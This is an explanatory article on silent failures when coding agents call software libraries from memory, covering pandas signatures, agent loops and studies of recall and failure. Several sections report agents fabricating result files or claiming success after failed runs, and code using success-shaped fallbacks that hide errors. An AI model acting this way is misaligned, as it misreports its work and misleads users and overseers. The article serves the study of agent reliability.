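# Silent errors when coding agents call software libraries from memory

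## How a coding agent comes to call a library function

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, reading files and command output between steps. Much of the code that agents write calls software libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote and that a program can load. A script that sorts a table or fits a curve may need only a few lines, because a library function does the sorting or fitting. To write those lines, the agent has to be right about the function's name, the arguments it accepts, what it does when the caller omits one, and where it puts the result.

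Agents often write library calls from memory, meaning what the model learned in training, without opening the documentation or the installed code. If the memory is wrong, the program may stop with an error message, which the agent can read and act on. It may also run to the end and produce a number or table that looks right but is wrong. A failure with no error or other signal that the agent or user acts on is a silent failure. Much of what researchers know about silent failures in library calls comes from scientific and numerical software, where they can check results against known correct values.

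### One call, piece by piece

pandas is a Python library for working with tables. Suppose a program has loaded a table of products, with one row per product and a column headed "price", and stored it under the name `prices`. This line sorts the table from the dearest product to the cheapest:

```python
ranked = prices.sort_values(by="price", ascending=False)
```

The entry point is the function, class, method or command that a program calls to use a library. Here it is `sort_values`, a method, which is a function that belongs to an object (here, the table in front of the dot). The brackets hold the arguments, the information passed to the method. `by="price"` picks the column to sort on, and `ascending=False` sets descending order. The method returns a sorted table, and `ranked =` stores that table under a new name. The `prices` table stays in its original order.

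Both arguments in this line are passed by name, and Python's glossary calls them keyword arguments. Positional arguments are passed without a name, and Python matches them to parameters by their order. The keyword call `complex(real=3, imag=5)` and the positional call `complex(3, 5)` produce the same complex number.

A function's signature is the list of its arguments, with their names, order and default values. For `sort_values`, the documentation of pandas until recently gave a signature with eight arguments, four of which are enough for this example:

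```python
sort_values(by, *, ascending=True, na_position='last',
            ignore_index=False, ...)
```

The dots stand for the other four arguments: `axis`, which comes second in the full list and sets whether the method sorts rows or columns; `inplace`, which sets whether it reorders the original table; `kind`, the sorting algorithm; and `key`, a function to apply to the values before sorting. Seven of the eight arguments have a default, the value the library uses if the caller leaves the argument out. The caller must supply the eighth, `by`. The star means that the caller must name every argument after it.

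The sorting line sets two of the eight parameters and leaves six at their defaults, some of which affect the result. Because `na_position` is `'last'`, rows with no price go to the end whether the sort is ascending or descending. The default algorithm may change the order of products with equal prices. Because `ignore_index` is `False`, each row keeps the label it had before the sort. If the original table was numbered from 0 as usual, a later line that selects the row labelled 0 from `ranked` will get the first product in the original table, which may not be the most expensive.

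A function's signature can change between versions of a library, because each new version may add, rename or remove things. Version 1.1 of pandas, for example, added a `key` argument to `sort_values`. Neither that version nor version 1.0 had the star, so a caller could write `prices.sort_values("price", 0, False)` and rely on the order of the arguments. Later versions reject that call with an error.

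pandas is still changing. Version 3.1.0, dated 22 October 2026, deprecates the `inplace` argument of `sort_values` and of ten other methods (pandas, *What's new in 3.1.0*, 2026). This means that the argument still works, but the developers have announced that they plan to remove it in version 4.0.

A new version of a library can also change what a call does, even when the call is written the same way. In pandas, the function `read_csv` loads a table from a text file, and its option `dtype="category"` treats a column as a set of categories. Under the function's default settings, that option kept a column of zip codes as text before version 3.1.0. From 3.1.0, it converts them to whole numbers and drops their leading zeros. The same line can therefore be right on one machine and wrong on another, depending on the installed version of pandas, which the line doesn't show.

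### The agent's loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents and found variations on a single loop in all of them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop's steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

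The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command in the shell (the text interface to the computer). If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message without a tool call, which ends the turn.

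In a turn involving the table of products, the model might first request the top few lines of the file to get the column names. It then writes a script containing the `sort_values` line, and the harness runs the script and returns the printed output. If Python stops with an error, the output includes the error message, and the model can revise the script and run it again. If the printed table looks sensible, the model writes a closing message and stops.

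The starting prompt doesn't have to include the names or versions of the libraries installed on the machine. According to Bolin, it contains the user's request, the list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions, optional instructions from the developer and the user, and the working directory and type of shell. Unless somebody has put the library information in the instructions, the model can get it only by running a command or reading a file.

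Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* divides its coding agent's loop into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The phases blend together, and the model chooses what each step requires. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The later steps follow from the error message that the failing tests produce, but a request to rank some products starts with no such message.

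The model also largely decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to running agents in loops, describes an ordinary turn as ending when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context, and the agent "hands back something it believes works". Some harnesses add their own conditions. Barbaste and colleagues describe one agent, Aider, that checks the code for errors after each edit and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times by default. Another, Hermes, rejects a final answer if the model has changed code files without producing fresh evidence that they work. In most of the eleven agents, though, the turn ends once the model stops requesting tools.

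### What the agent could look up

An agent that is about to write the `sort_values` line has several ways to check it first, and most of them take one command.

The official documentation has a page for the function. In the current pandas documentation, this page describes each argument and the return value, and includes examples on a small table. Each version of the library has its own page, so the agent needs to know which version it is using to choose the right one.

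Python's `help()` command can also display the documentation for a function that is written inside a library's code. EdCarp's *Programming with Python*, an introductory course, teaches the command in the same lesson as writing functions. `help(prices.sort_values)` prints the documentation that came with the installed copy of pandas, so the text is for the right version.

`inspect.signature()` returns only the list of arguments, with their names, order and defaults, again from the installed copy. According to the documentation of Python's *inspect* module, some built-in functions written in C provide no information about their arguments, and the command raises an error when it can find no signature. A signature can also leave out the actual value of a default. In pandas 3.1.0, the entry for `inplace` shows a placeholder, `<no_default>`, and a reader has to go to the text underneath to learn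 that the default is `False`.

The agent can answer most of the remaining questions by reading the source code, since that is what will run. It can open the library's files like any others, or use `inspect.getsource()` to get the code of a single function. That command also fails for functions built into Python itself, and reading source code takes more work than reading a signature, because one function often passes its arguments on to several others.

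A web search can turn up release notes, questions from other users and worked examples, each written for whatever version its writer had. Codex has a search tool, but the configuration that Bolin prints turns off external web access. Finally, the user may have installed an agent skill, which is a folder of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent loads before using a particular tool or library. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 163 skills for scientific work.

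Coding agents usually have the access they need to look up a library function before calling it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can run any command its user could run in the terminal. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest agent that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has the shell as its only tool, but that is enough to start Python, look up a function's signature and open a library's source files.

Calling from memory uses none of these sources. The model generates the whole script in one go and produces the function names and arguments from its training, as it does the rest of the text. A lookup is a separate tool call. The model has to request it, and the harness has to run it and add the output to the prompt before the model writes the line. The loop allows a lookup but doesn't require one, and agents often skip it because of their training and the extra steps involved.

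### Four things a remembered call can get wrong

A call that the model writes from memory can go wrong in four places:

1. Entry point: the call uses a function that the installed library does not have, or one that exists and does a different job, such as `sort_index`, which sorts a table by its row labels.
2. Argument names: the call passes a value under a name that the function does not accept, such as `column="price"`, or under a name that means something else there, such as `key`, which expects a function to apply to the values before sorting.
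3. Defaults: the call leaves out an argument in the mistaken belief that the library will fill in a particular value, for instance that `sort_values` puts the highest price first unless told otherwise.
4. Output location: the program looks for the result in the wrong place, for instance in `prices`, when the sorted table exists only as the value that the function returned.

The output location may be a return value, as here, or a field of an object, or a file at some path.

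Some of the instructions that people and programs write for agents include warnings about such slips. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how agents improve, prints skill texts for software engineering that contain two of these warnings. One is about agents that replace the exact name or signature in a task with one that only sounds conventional. The other is about tokenizers, which split text into the units that a language model reads. When a task requires an exact count under the package's documented conventions, agents improvise the call, choosing their own separators and flags. The skill text suggests that the agent run a small test, in which changing the separator or a flag must change the result, and then return to the documented default.

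The entry point and the argument names appear in the call itself, so a person or a program can look up `sort_values` or `by` in the documentation. The default and the output location usually don't appear there. When Python matches a call against a signature, it records only the arguments that the caller wrote out, not those that fall back on a default. For the sorting line, the record would include `by` and `ascending` but nothing about missing prices, equal prices or row labels.

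A careful programmer can write some of this into the call. Adding `na_position="last"` doesn't change the result, but it makes the choice visible to a reader. It is harder to show where the output goes. `ranked =` shows that the programmer expects the function to return the sorted table, but whether it does depends on the library. With `inplace=True`, in the versions that accept it, `sort_values` reorders `prices` and returns `None`, Python's marker for no value, so `ranked` holds `None` instead of a table.

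## What makes a failure silent

A script can go wrong at several points between the code and the person who uses its result. The table below lists tests for six of these points, in order, and gives one way the script that ranks products by price could fail each.

| Test | A script that fails it |
|---|---|
| The code parses | It lacks a closing bracket |
| Its names exist | It calls `prices.sort_value`, which pandas does not have |
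| It runs to the end | It sorts by a column headed "cost", which the table does not have |
| Its output has the right structure | It prints `None` where the table should be |
| Its values are right | It omits `ascending=False`, so the cheapest product comes first |
| The result is where the user will look | It saves the ranking in a temporary folder, and the user opens last week's file |

A failure is silent when the result fails at least one of these tests but passes every test that anyone applied. If the script omits `ascending=False` and the user checks only that the table has the right columns, the failure is silent. But a user who knows which product is most expensive will notice that it isn't at the top. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use the similar term "fail-silent" for nearly the opposite, a component that produces nothing when it can't produce the right result.

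Python checks that the code parses, that its names exist and that it runs. It looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them, so a misspelt method usually causes an error during the run. Somebody has to choose any further checks. A structural check looks at form, such as whether a file exists or has the right number of rows. A value check compares the contents with an oracle, an independent source of the right answer or of a property it must have. Checking that the output is in the right place requires knowing where the user will look for it.

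A result can pass a careful check and still be in the wrong place. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent asked to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` with particular access rights. Its first command used `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights but was not installed on the machine. The agent took the error message to mean that it lacked permission, and eventually created the folder under its own home directory. It then listed the folder's access rights and found them all set as required.

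### Silent to whom

The same mistake can raise an error in one programming language and pass silently in another. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026), a study of errors in model-written code, gives the example of a program written for the wrong input format. In Java and Rust, the functions that read input raise an error. The usual functions in C and C++ skip whitespace and report nothing, and the program produces a wrong answer.

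Formal languages differ in the same way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested models that translate problems into a form a solver can process, and distinguished outputs that don't run from those that run but are wrong. Before any repair, every failed output from the hosted models on planning problems ran without an error. On constraint problems, where a solver looks for values that satisfy a set of rules, 39.1% of the failed outputs did.

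Whether a failure is silent also depends on who or what is checking for it. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, described cloud systems whose failure detectors showed nothing while applications were already in trouble, and called this "differential observability". Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, applied the idea to a personal-assistant agent system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single pieces of code. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system had failed but every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. People looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, and unit tests caught almost none.

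Wu included only incidents that the automatic indicators had missed, which partly explains the tests' poor score. One incident is more informative than the totals. A component looked for a registry file in three places, but the production system kept it somewhere else, so the component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. Its unit tests passed throughout because whoever wrote them had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption.

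Tests can also be sound but cover the wrong property. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined agents' code repairs that compiled and passed their tests but left a security hole open or added a new one. Those failures were silent to the tests, though a security check might have caught them.

### Invented calls and faulty tools

When a coding agent calls a function or passes an argument that has never existed, the program usually stops with an error message that names it. Silent errors come from the same faulty memory, but they mostly involve names that exist, as when the agent misremembers a default value.

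A library or tool can also return a wrong or incomplete result to a correct call, and rechecking the signature won't reveal this. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looks for such cases in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and programs. A request to a database passes through a wrapper, the platform's own code for that database, and then through the database's API. The paper counts an interaction as a silent failure if the call appeared to succeed, the returned information was insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately disclosed this to the agent or user.

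One agent read the documentation, release notes and reported issues for each tool and listed suspected failures. Another agent ran queries meant to trigger them, and the first agent judged the results. This automatic audit covered 63 tools. Two of the researchers then checked 15 of those tools by hand, using 198 test cases, and confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Because the queries targeted suspected faults, 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often such tools fail in ordinary use.

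In one example, searches of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank returned at most 1,000 records, although the database holds more than 61,000, and the agent treated the partial list as complete. The agent itself caused a few of the failures. When a query asked for clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 Violations", the agent searched for the whole phrase. The correct search term was just "FDAAA 801", so the search returned nothing. The agent also read a score of 500 from the ChIP-Atlas database as a raw count. The documentation defines the score as −10 log₁₀(*q*), where *q* is a measure of statistical significance, so 500 means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰. These two errors resemble a wrongly remembered library call, since the first is a wrong argument value and the second is a misunderstanding of what the output means.

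### Misread tasks

An agent can make every call correctly and still solve the wrong problem. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 bug reports, ten from each of five projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Each model tried every bug five times using the shell-only Mini-SWE-Agent, for 1,000 runs in all. Mehta compared how often a model submitted a patch (a set of code changes) with how often the patch passed the project's tests.

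If a model submitted a patch on all five runs of a task and none passed, Mehta called the result a silent semantic failure. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's failing runs that came from such tasks.

| Model | Submitted a patch | Patch passed | Silent semantic failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
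| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

For GPT-5, 139 of the 250 runs failed. The 19 tasks account for 95 of those failures, or 68%. All four models now have successors, so the rates are out of date.

One of the bugs was in Astropy, a library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, Astropy converted it to another type without notice, and the fix was to delete the four lines that did so. Claude thought the task was to keep the conversion and add a warning about a future change. Each of its five runs took 30 to 50 steps, and none produced a passing patch. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. Better knowledge of the library's signatures would not have helped either model, because both misunderstood what the user wanted.

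A monitor that counts submitted patches would miss Mehta's failures, but the project's tests expose all of them. The evidence that the failures come from misreading is weaker. It rests largely on the similarity between a model's wrong patches for the same task. GPT-5's scored 0.27 for textual overlap, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks. But patches for one bug would resemble each other anyway, since they tend to edit the same code. A model that misremembers a library call may also repeat the error on every run, so some of the 63 silent semantic failures in the table could be memory errors.

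Two other experiments are relevant to the misreading explanation. Asking the model to state its understanding of the bug before editing barely changed pass rates, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, using ten tasks and 50 runs per model. Each model edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs.

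### Fabricated results

A wrong library call produces a number that the program computed, whereas a fabricated result is something the agent presents as the output of a computation that never ran.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested what agents do when a data service refuses them access. With the study's layer for delivering errors switched off, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file on two of six tasks and Qwen3-32B on three of six. Neither model had the data, so the contents were made up. With the layer on, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The samples are tiny, but they show that a failure can be silent to a user who opens the file even though the agent received the refusal.

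Fabrication often follows an earlier failure. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. An agent can therefore make a wrong call and later make up a result in the same run.

Intent is harder to establish. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug put an error page into the text that a model was to summarise, and the model produced an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Wu blames the system for supplying polluted text and argues that the model did what its training had prepared it to do. The record of the run is a better guide than motive because it shows whether any command produced the reported result.

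### Warnings and false reports of success

Some failures are silent even though they produce a signal, because a signal counts only if it changes what the agent or user does. The component in Wu's system that ran unfiltered for five days had logged a line about the problem, but nobody read it.

Agents also overlook error signals. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Before the run became unrecoverable, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

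A program can also report success after a fatal error. When a program ends, it gives the shell a number called its exit status, and zero means success. Some programs, including certain nuclear-physics codes, write an error message in their output but still end with zero. The failure is then silent unless the agent reads the output and sees the message.

Checks can also fail silently. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had been running empty strings for months. A check that examines nothing doesn't count as a test that somebody applied, even if it passes every day.

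### Code that hides its own errors

Python programs can intercept an error with a `try`/`except` block. Python runs the lines under `try`, and if one of them raises an error, it runs the lines under `except` instead of stopping:

```python
try:
    ranked = prices.sort_values(column="price", ascending=False)
except Exception:
    ranked = prices
```

`sort_values` has no argument called `column`, so the call raises an error. Without the block, the script would stop and the agent would see its mistake. Instead, the fallback leaves the unsorted table in `ranked`, and the script runs to the end without reporting an error. It prints a table with the right rows and columns, but with the rows in the wrong order.

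DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, saw this habit when it built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in 2025. In a journal app, the agent had used a placeholder instead of the real key for an outside service. When the request for a summary failed, the app displayed a stock sentence that began "Today was a good day".

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) measured how common such patterns are, using a program that scans code for signs of concealed failure. It compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 files written by people, matched by language and file size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, and the human files 0.242. The widest gap was in error handling, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. In Python, the rates were 0.293 and 0.129 per file, although an earlier pilot with 100 Python files on each side found almost no difference. The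 scanner's severity ratings are rules of thumb, and some of the fallbacks it flags are intentional.

Parris suggests that human raters may penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong result during training, so models learn to avoid crashes. The study didn't compare models before and after such training, so this remains a hypothesis. Matsen Group's *Writing scientific code using agents* offers a simpler explanation, that models learn from ordinary software, where continuing after an error is often good practice, as when a web server receives bad input. A scientific analysis should instead stop at the first sign of unexpected data, and the group instructs its agents to write code that does so.

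The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* similarly forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks (the equivalent in some other languages) and "success-shaped fallbacks". Asking a model to review the code may not be enough. Parris had one model review three files that the scanner had flagged. In two of them, the model passed every check that the scanner had failed, seven in one file and eight in the other.

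### From the error to the first sign

A failure can be silent for a while and then become loud. To measure the delay, Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs covered 89 tasks, seven models and three agent programs, and 1,184 of them failed. A model drafted notes on each run, and human annotators checked them and settled the labels. For each failed run, they marked three steps:

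- The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign is the first output that showed something was wrong, if there was any.

The annotators chose the decisive error, lock-in and the first sign in hindsight. Lock-in means that no recovery followed, which doesn't prove recovery was impossible. The number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in is the fix window, and the number from lock-in to the first sign is the observability lag. The lag can be negative because the first sign sometimes appears before lock-in, while the agent could still recover.

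The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16. The median fix window was only one step, which can differ from the gap between those medians because the window is measured within each run. The first-sign figure excludes runs that never produced a sign, so it understates how long failures stay hidden.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. The agent started in the folder `/app`. At step 2, it tried to find the repository and move into it:

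```bash
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

`find` looks for a folder called `.git`, which marks a repository. `dirname` gets the folder that contains it, and `cd` moves there. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed that it had worked. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a `cd` that failed silently. The command can also succeed without changing folders. If `find` finds nothing, `dirname` returns a dot, which stands for the current folder, so `cd` stays there. Either way, the agent was still in `/app`, and this was the decisive error.

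At step 6, the agent checked the current Git branch and tried to create one called `main`. These commands normally return an error outside a repository, but the published transcript shows no output. The annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote every page of the site in `/app` without an error. At step 23, it tried to add the files to the repository, and Git reported that there wasn't one.

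The fix window was four steps and the observability lag was 17, so the first sign of the error came 21 steps after the error itself. The pages may have been fine, but they were in the wrong folder. The failure was noticed only because the task ended with a Git command. If the user had asked only for the pages, the agent could have finished without seeing any error.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could spot such failures early by reading the opening part of a run and judging whether it had passed lock-in. Given only the task's name, this monitor caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. For runs that failed because the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. Those runs can look orderly to an observer who doesn't know what the user asked for.

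The annotators also sorted the decisive errors by cause. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the machine, as in the wrong-folder case. Gaps in knowledge came next at 24.0%, which includes both missing knowledge of a library or tool and missing knowledge of the subject.

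## Why agents rely on memory instead of checking

A coding agent can usually look up a library function with one command, yet it often writes the call from memory. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models remember different versions of the same library. They argue that an agent consults documentation or inspects an installed package only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An agent that is unaware a function has changed has no such gap to recognise, so it writes the call it remembers. If that call runs, nothing prompts the agent to check.

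An error message can also prompt a lookup. With that added, the argument has three premises:

1. An agent looks up a library call only if it notices a gap in its knowledge or meets an error.
2. Some misremembered calls run without an error.
3. When a model misremembers a call, it usually doesn't notice a gap.

If all three premises hold, usually nothing will prompt an agent to check a misremembered call that runs. The evidence on each premise comes from different studies, most of which used different models.

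### What prompts an agent to look something up

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied what agents read during real work. They extracted 94,813 events, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, from 557 coding sessions that developers had contributed to a public collection. Claude Code was used in 380 of the sessions. Only 3,033 events (3.2%) involved documentation, and 241 sessions had no such events.

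| Type of document | Share of documentation events |
|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md | 35.4% |
| Agents' own plans and working notes | 25.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 9.9% |
| Configuration | 6.8% |
| README files | 6.5% |
| API references, which list functions and their arguments | 1.3% |
| Troubleshooting guides | 0.4% |

These figures include documents that the agents wrote or edited. Agents read or searched an API reference only 37 times in the whole sample. Some of those references may have described the project's own functions instead of an outside library's.

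Gao and Chen looked at the four events before each event to find out what prompted it. They classified 70.2% as self-initiated, meaning the agent acted on its own initiative or needed something for its current work. Another 20.4% followed an instruction from the user, and 7.5% followed a failure, such as a tool error or a failed test. Among reading and searching events alone, 62.5% were self-initiated and 9.7% followed a failure.

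Agents therefore often open documents without meeting an error. It is harder to tell whether they had noticed a gap, because a log of tool calls doesn't show why an agent opened a file, and a file opened in response to a prompt more than four events earlier would be counted as opened on the agent's own initiative. The first premise is easier to believe for library references, since agents hardly ever opened them at all.

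After a failure, agents were more likely to look at code than at documentation. Across 2,034 failures, the agent's first step was to read code in 31.0% of cases, retry the same action in 19.9%, edit something in 15.3%, search the code in 12.3% and read documentation in 5.4%. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent openly used a document to check code it had written. Agents were also less likely to run a test within three events after consulting a document (0.5%) than at other times (2.2%), and the difference remained after adjusting for the stage of the work.

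The 37 lookups are a minimum because the study could detect only lookups in the repository's documentation files. The count excludes any visits to the pandas website or calls to `help()`.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of how agents behave during coding tasks, found a similar habit when the relevant files were readily available. Agents completed functions without inspecting the other files those functions depended on. When asked to delete an irrelevant file, they deleted the wrong one without checking which files imported which.

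### When a wrong call produces an error

Many misremembered calls stop the program. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that models had written for fast-changing frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain and AutoGen. It found 228 errors in 84 of the files. In 93 cases the code tried to import something real from the wrong place, in 79 it used a component without importing it, and in 28 it imported something that had never existed. Errors like these are mostly easy to notice, but the study counted only import problems, so its figures would not include a call with the wrong default.

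An agent that sees an error can often repair the call. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 Python problems, each tied to a stated version of one of 26 libraries and to a documented change in that library. Each problem has one short visible test and a larger set of hidden tests. When a model's first answer failed, the researchers showed it the visible test's error and let it try again. GPT-4.1's score rose from 49.1% to 76.8% on the visible tests but only from 48.5% to 63.4% on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores widened for every model, which suggests that the models mainly fixed the errors that the visible test exposed.

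An error can also occur without reaching the agent. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents had to fix a bug in a project whose instruction file contained an outdated test command. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents piped its output through `tail` or `head`, which keep only the last or first lines. By default, the shell reports the exit status of the last program in such a chain, so it reported success even though the test command had failed.

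In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. In all 40 runs with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the first such call printed a message that the folder was missing but still counted as a success. In 19 of those 40 runs, the agent first checked its bug fix with a command that ran no tests. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the missing error flags created extra work but did not change the outcome.

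When a misremembered library call runs without an error, the agent gets no signal that it should check the call. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) contrasts tools that run code, which return explicit errors, with web search, which nearly always returns something and makes agents overconfident. A wrong call that runs is closer to web search. Wrong programs that run are common in scientific work. Kassis and colleagues cite an analysis of a benchmark for data-driven discovery, which found that most of the failed programs ran but did the wrong thing, often because they misused specialist tools.

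### How well models remember changing libraries

Cipollone and colleagues compared what models remember with 29 versions of three Python libraries: ten of PyTorch, for neural networks, ten of NumPy, for numerical arrays, and nine of SciPy, for scientific computing. They installed each version, listed its functions and signatures, and kept only the functions that the official documentation also listed. They call a function stable if its signature was the same in every version, and evolving if it appeared, disappeared or changed. Between 33% and 71% of functions are evolving, depending on the library.

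Thirteen models answered about 124,000 questions of three kinds:

- API calling: the model sees code from a public repository that uses a known version of the library, with one call removed, and fills in the call.
- API identification: the model gets a module and a description of a function with the name removed, and supplies the name.
- Signature recall: the model gets a function's full name and the library version, and writes out the signature.

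Because the researchers had a list of every function in every version, a program could sort the wrong answers into classes by looking them up:

| Class of error | Meaning | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Valid but unintended | The function exists in this version but is not the one required | Invalid |
| Anachronistic | It exists in another version of the library but not in this one | Anachronistic |
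| Invented | It exists in none of the versions | Unknown |

Only the anachronistic and invented classes apply to arguments. Some arguments in the invented class may work, because some functions accept named arguments that their signatures don't list.

The next table shows results for six of the models. The stable and evolving scores are averages over the tasks. The last three columns cover signature recall for functions whose signatures had changed. They include the percentages of the model's arguments that were anachronistic and invented, in that order.

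| Model | Stable score | Evolving score | PyTorch arguments | NumPy arguments | SciPy arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 11.5 / 27.0 | 6.9 / 11.2 | 10.3 / 29.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 / 26.3 | 6.4 / 9.7 | 10.7 / 29.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 4.0 / 6.1 | 4.5 / 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 4.6 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.5 / 14.1 | 5.4 / 6.0 | 6.4 / 20.7 |
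| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 10.8 / 27.0 | 6.7 / 10.8 | 9.1 / 30.3 |

Every model did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones, by about six points for GPT-5.5 and eleven to thirteen for the weakest models. The researchers also rank the models by a single score. For each version, they take the harmonic mean of the stable and evolving scores, which is low if either score is low. They average these means over the versions, then subtract half the standard deviation of the evolving score across versions and half the rate of anachronistic errors. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 85.1, because its scores varied less from version to version.

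Models made far fewer argument errors when filling in a call than when writing out a whole signature. In PyTorch code, only 4.0% of the arguments GPT-5.5 wrote were anachronistic or invented, but it supplied just 89.2% of the expected arguments. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models write only the arguments they are most confident about. That would avoid errors, but it leaves any missing optional argument at its default.

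When GPT-5.5 filled in calls to evolving PyTorch functions, only 0.4% of its answers used anachronistic function names, while 3.7% used invented names and 5.1% used valid but unintended ones. The researchers attribute the rarity of anachronistic names to models falling back on common functions that exist in most versions, which hides their lack of information about the version in question.

The benchmark compares names and doesn't run the code, so it can't measure how many of these mistakes would be silent. An unintended function might raise an error because its arguments don't fit. Or it might do the job just as well. Misra and colleagues point out that a working solution can use different functions from the reference solution.

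### Stating the version, and thinking for longer

Telling models which library version a program used barely changed their accuracy in a test by Cipollone and colleagues, who added a comment with the library's name and version to the code. The models changed some of their answers, but the new answers were right no more often than the old ones.

Another addition to the prompt, a description of the function, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description was the opening summary from the function's documentation page, cut to at most 600 characters, with the function's name and signature removed. It told the model what the missing call was supposed to do. The researchers describe the gain as a benefit of documentation, but it shows that models can often name a function once they know its purpose, not how much they would gain from reading the signature or the full page.

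All of these results come from models that answered at once. The researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. Scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still grew from the oldest version to the newest:

| Model | Gap without reasoning, oldest to newest | Gap with reasoning, oldest to newest |
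|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 to 24.8 points | 5.2 to 21.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 to 20.2 points | 5.5 to 17.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 to 11.5 points | 4.7 to 10.9 points |

When models used reasoning, stating the library version helped slightly, by 1.7 to 2.8 points on evolving functions. Reasoning can help a model use what it remembers, but it can't supply an argument name the model never learned.

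In one further test, Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool and time to reason. It received 16,444 prompts, each with the version stated, and never searched. However, the instructions told the model to output only the replacement text, and it could easily have taken that as a reason not to use a tool. The result is therefore weaker support than it appears for the claim that models don't notice gaps in their knowledge.

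The researchers acknowledge that the other tests offered no tools. These tests measure the memory that an agent starts from, but they do not measure how often an agent would run `help()`, hit an error and recover, or find the right signature elsewhere in the project.

### Why rare functions are harder to remember

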